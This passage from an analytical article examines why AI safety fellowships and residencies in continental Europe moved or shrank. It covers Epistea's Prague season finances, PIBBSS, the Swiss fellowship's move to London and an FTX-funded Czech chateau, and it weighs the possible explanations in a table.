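Epistea had also started to charge for desks, at €880 a month, a price it said was based on what the house cost to run. Membership would have brought in €44,000 a month with all 50 desks taken at the full price, but only €17,600 with 20 members. Rent and most salaries don't fall in proportion to membership, so Epistea would have had to make up the difference. Discounts for people on low incomes would have made the difference larger, and Epistea was looking for money to pay for those too.

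Short programmes make this harder because their participants soon leave. PIBBSS brought 18 residents to Fixed Point for six weeks in 2023. At full price, which PIBBSS may not have paid, their desks would have cost nearly €24,000. When PIBBSS moved to London in 2024, Epistea lost that possible income and some of the people who made the house attractive to others. Pivotal's staff described the same weakness in Switzerland, where a busy summer did little for the rest of the year.

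None of this proves that the season ended for lack of money, or that it ended at all. Epistea was describing its situation in 2023 and may have found a funder later.

### The FTX grant for a chateau

Accounts of effective altruism in the Czech Republic often mention FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent supporter of the movement. *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (Gamboa, 2022) reported that the FTX Foundation and related charities said they had given away $190 million.

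Some of that money went to the Czech Republic, though no one has shown that any went to the Prague Fall Season. The blog Balloon Juice quotes a Forbes report that the foundation gave $4.5 million in July 2022 to the European Summer Program on Rationality, a Czech educational charity. About $3.5 million of the grant reportedly paid for a chateau. Irena Kotíková, who also led Epistea, applied for the grant.

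The grant went to a different association, to pay for a chateau in Hostačov, outside Prague. The two projects are easy to confuse because the grant came after the decision to hold the first season but before the season opened. AFFINE held its month-long seminar at the chateau in 2026, so the grant did eventually help an AI safety programme on the continent.

### Testing the explanations

The table lists several possible explanations for the changes. "Documented" means that an organiser gave the reason publicly, "inferred" means that known facts fit the explanation but no organiser has confirmed it, and "unsupported" means that there is little or no evidence for it. For Prague, the change to explain is the narrower, cheaper season of 2023, since nobody has established that the season later ended.

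| Explanation | Swiss fellowship's move | PIBBSS's move | Prague season's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small local network | Documented | Inferred | Unsupported |
| Short grants | Unsupported | Unsupported | Inferred |
| Collapse of FTX | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Distance from mentors | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Small applicant pool | Inferred | Unsupported | Unsupported |
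| Few organisers | Inferred | Unsupported | Inferred |
| Change of priorities | Inferred | Unsupported | Documented |

**Short grants.** Until late 2024, each published grant to the two fellowships covered one summer, and the money often came late. Open Philanthropy dates its support for CHERI to May 2023, but CHERI had planned to choose its fellows by the end of April, and they were due in Geneva on 3 July. The organisers may have heard informally about the grant before May, but renting rooms for a whole cohort is hard while waiting for a grant.

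This arrangement also makes more work for funders. Gooen estimated that a typical $20,000 project might take ten hours to evaluate and a $4 million project more than 60. That's $2,000 in grants per hour of evaluation for the small project and up to about $67,000 for the large one, so a funder who already trusts an organisation saves a lot of work by paying for several cohorts at once.

Still, short grants don't explain why the Swiss fellowship moved. Its first grant in London was also for a single summer, and it received money for several cohorts only later. Short grants are a more plausible explanation in Prague, because Epistea had a house to run between projects and said it needed long-term support.

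**The collapse of FTX.** All three programmes ran in 2023, the year after FTX collapsed, and both fellowships brought people together for longer than before. If losing FTX money had forced them to change, they would probably have started cutting costs that summer, though organisers with reserves could have delayed the cuts. It's also unclear who paid for CHERI in 2022 and for the first Prague season, so this explanation can't be ruled out, but a grant to another Czech association isn't evidence for it.

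Epistea was looking for money six months after the collapse, when many other organisations had probably just lost a donor and were doing the same. That may have made its search harder, but as a new organisation with a large house, it would have needed to raise money anyway.

**Distance from mentors.** The reader who asked about the move suggested that London would give fellows better access to mentors. Pivotal's staff replied that this wasn't a huge concern because they expected most mentor meetings to be online. PIBBSS mentors also advised people in Prague remotely. A larger network may still help organisers find mentors, but they can look for them from any city.

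**A small applicant pool.** CHERI had far fewer applicants in 2022 than Pivotal seems to have had in 2026. The move to London may explain some of the increase, but interest in AI had also grown enormously, and Pivotal offered a better-known programme with named mentors. Applications would probably have risen a lot by 2026 even if the programme had stayed in Geneva. The staff didn't mention applicant numbers when they explained the move.

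**Few organisers.** Small teams are vulnerable when people leave, as Epistea was when it lost most of its original staff during the pandemic. In 2022 Kotíková's new team was short of time, and she was also leading the chateau project. Both would be good reasons to plan a simpler second season.

In Switzerland, the change of directors may have made it easier to reconsider the location. PIBBSS had the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff in 2023 and still expanded, so a programme with a small team doesn't necessarily shrink.

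**A change of priorities.** Epistea said it had changed the season's subject because of feedback and its own experience, and it argued that group reasoning was neglected. In Switzerland, CHERI's change of subject may be linked to its move, but that is an inference. CHERI had emphasised governance in 2023, when its contacts with policy organisations in Geneva were an advantage. A programme with more technical AI research has less use for the United Nations library and more for an office shared with Apollo Research. The organisers may have moved because they wanted to do more technical work, or the move may have attracted more technical applicants.

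The small local network is the best-supported explanation for the Swiss fellowship's move. It's the only reason the organisers gave, and Gooen had described the problem three years earlier.

### What runs on the continent in 2025 and 2026

A small network does not seem to rule out every kind of AI safety programme on the continent. The calendar for 2026 included programmes that had chosen to run there more recently: AFFINE's seminar, ML4Good's bootcamps and the Human-Aligned AI Summer School.

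These programmes are all much shorter than a summer fellowship. An organiser can persuade senior researchers to visit for a few days, so the size of the local network matters less. Participants in a countryside chateau see little of any local network anyway, and AFFINE had mentors on site. The survival of these programmes therefore fits Pivotal's explanation quite well.

An eight-day bootcamp also fits a financial explanation, because it needs no summer stipend and only a week of accommodation, so a small grant may be enough. AFFINE's finances resemble Epistea's, since AFFINE's organisers had money for a first seminar before they had any for the longer programme they wanted to run afterwards. Donors seem willing to pay for one event on the continent before they commit to a permanent programme, which is how the Long-Term Future Fund treated CHERI in 2021.

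The longer fellowship AFFINE plans to add would be a better test of Pivotal's explanation. That explanation will look stronger if AFFINE's organisers find the money and still can't keep people in the field after the fellowship ends. If former fellows stay in the Czech Republic and start working together, Pivotal's staff may have been too pessimistic about what a fellowship can do for a place with few researchers.
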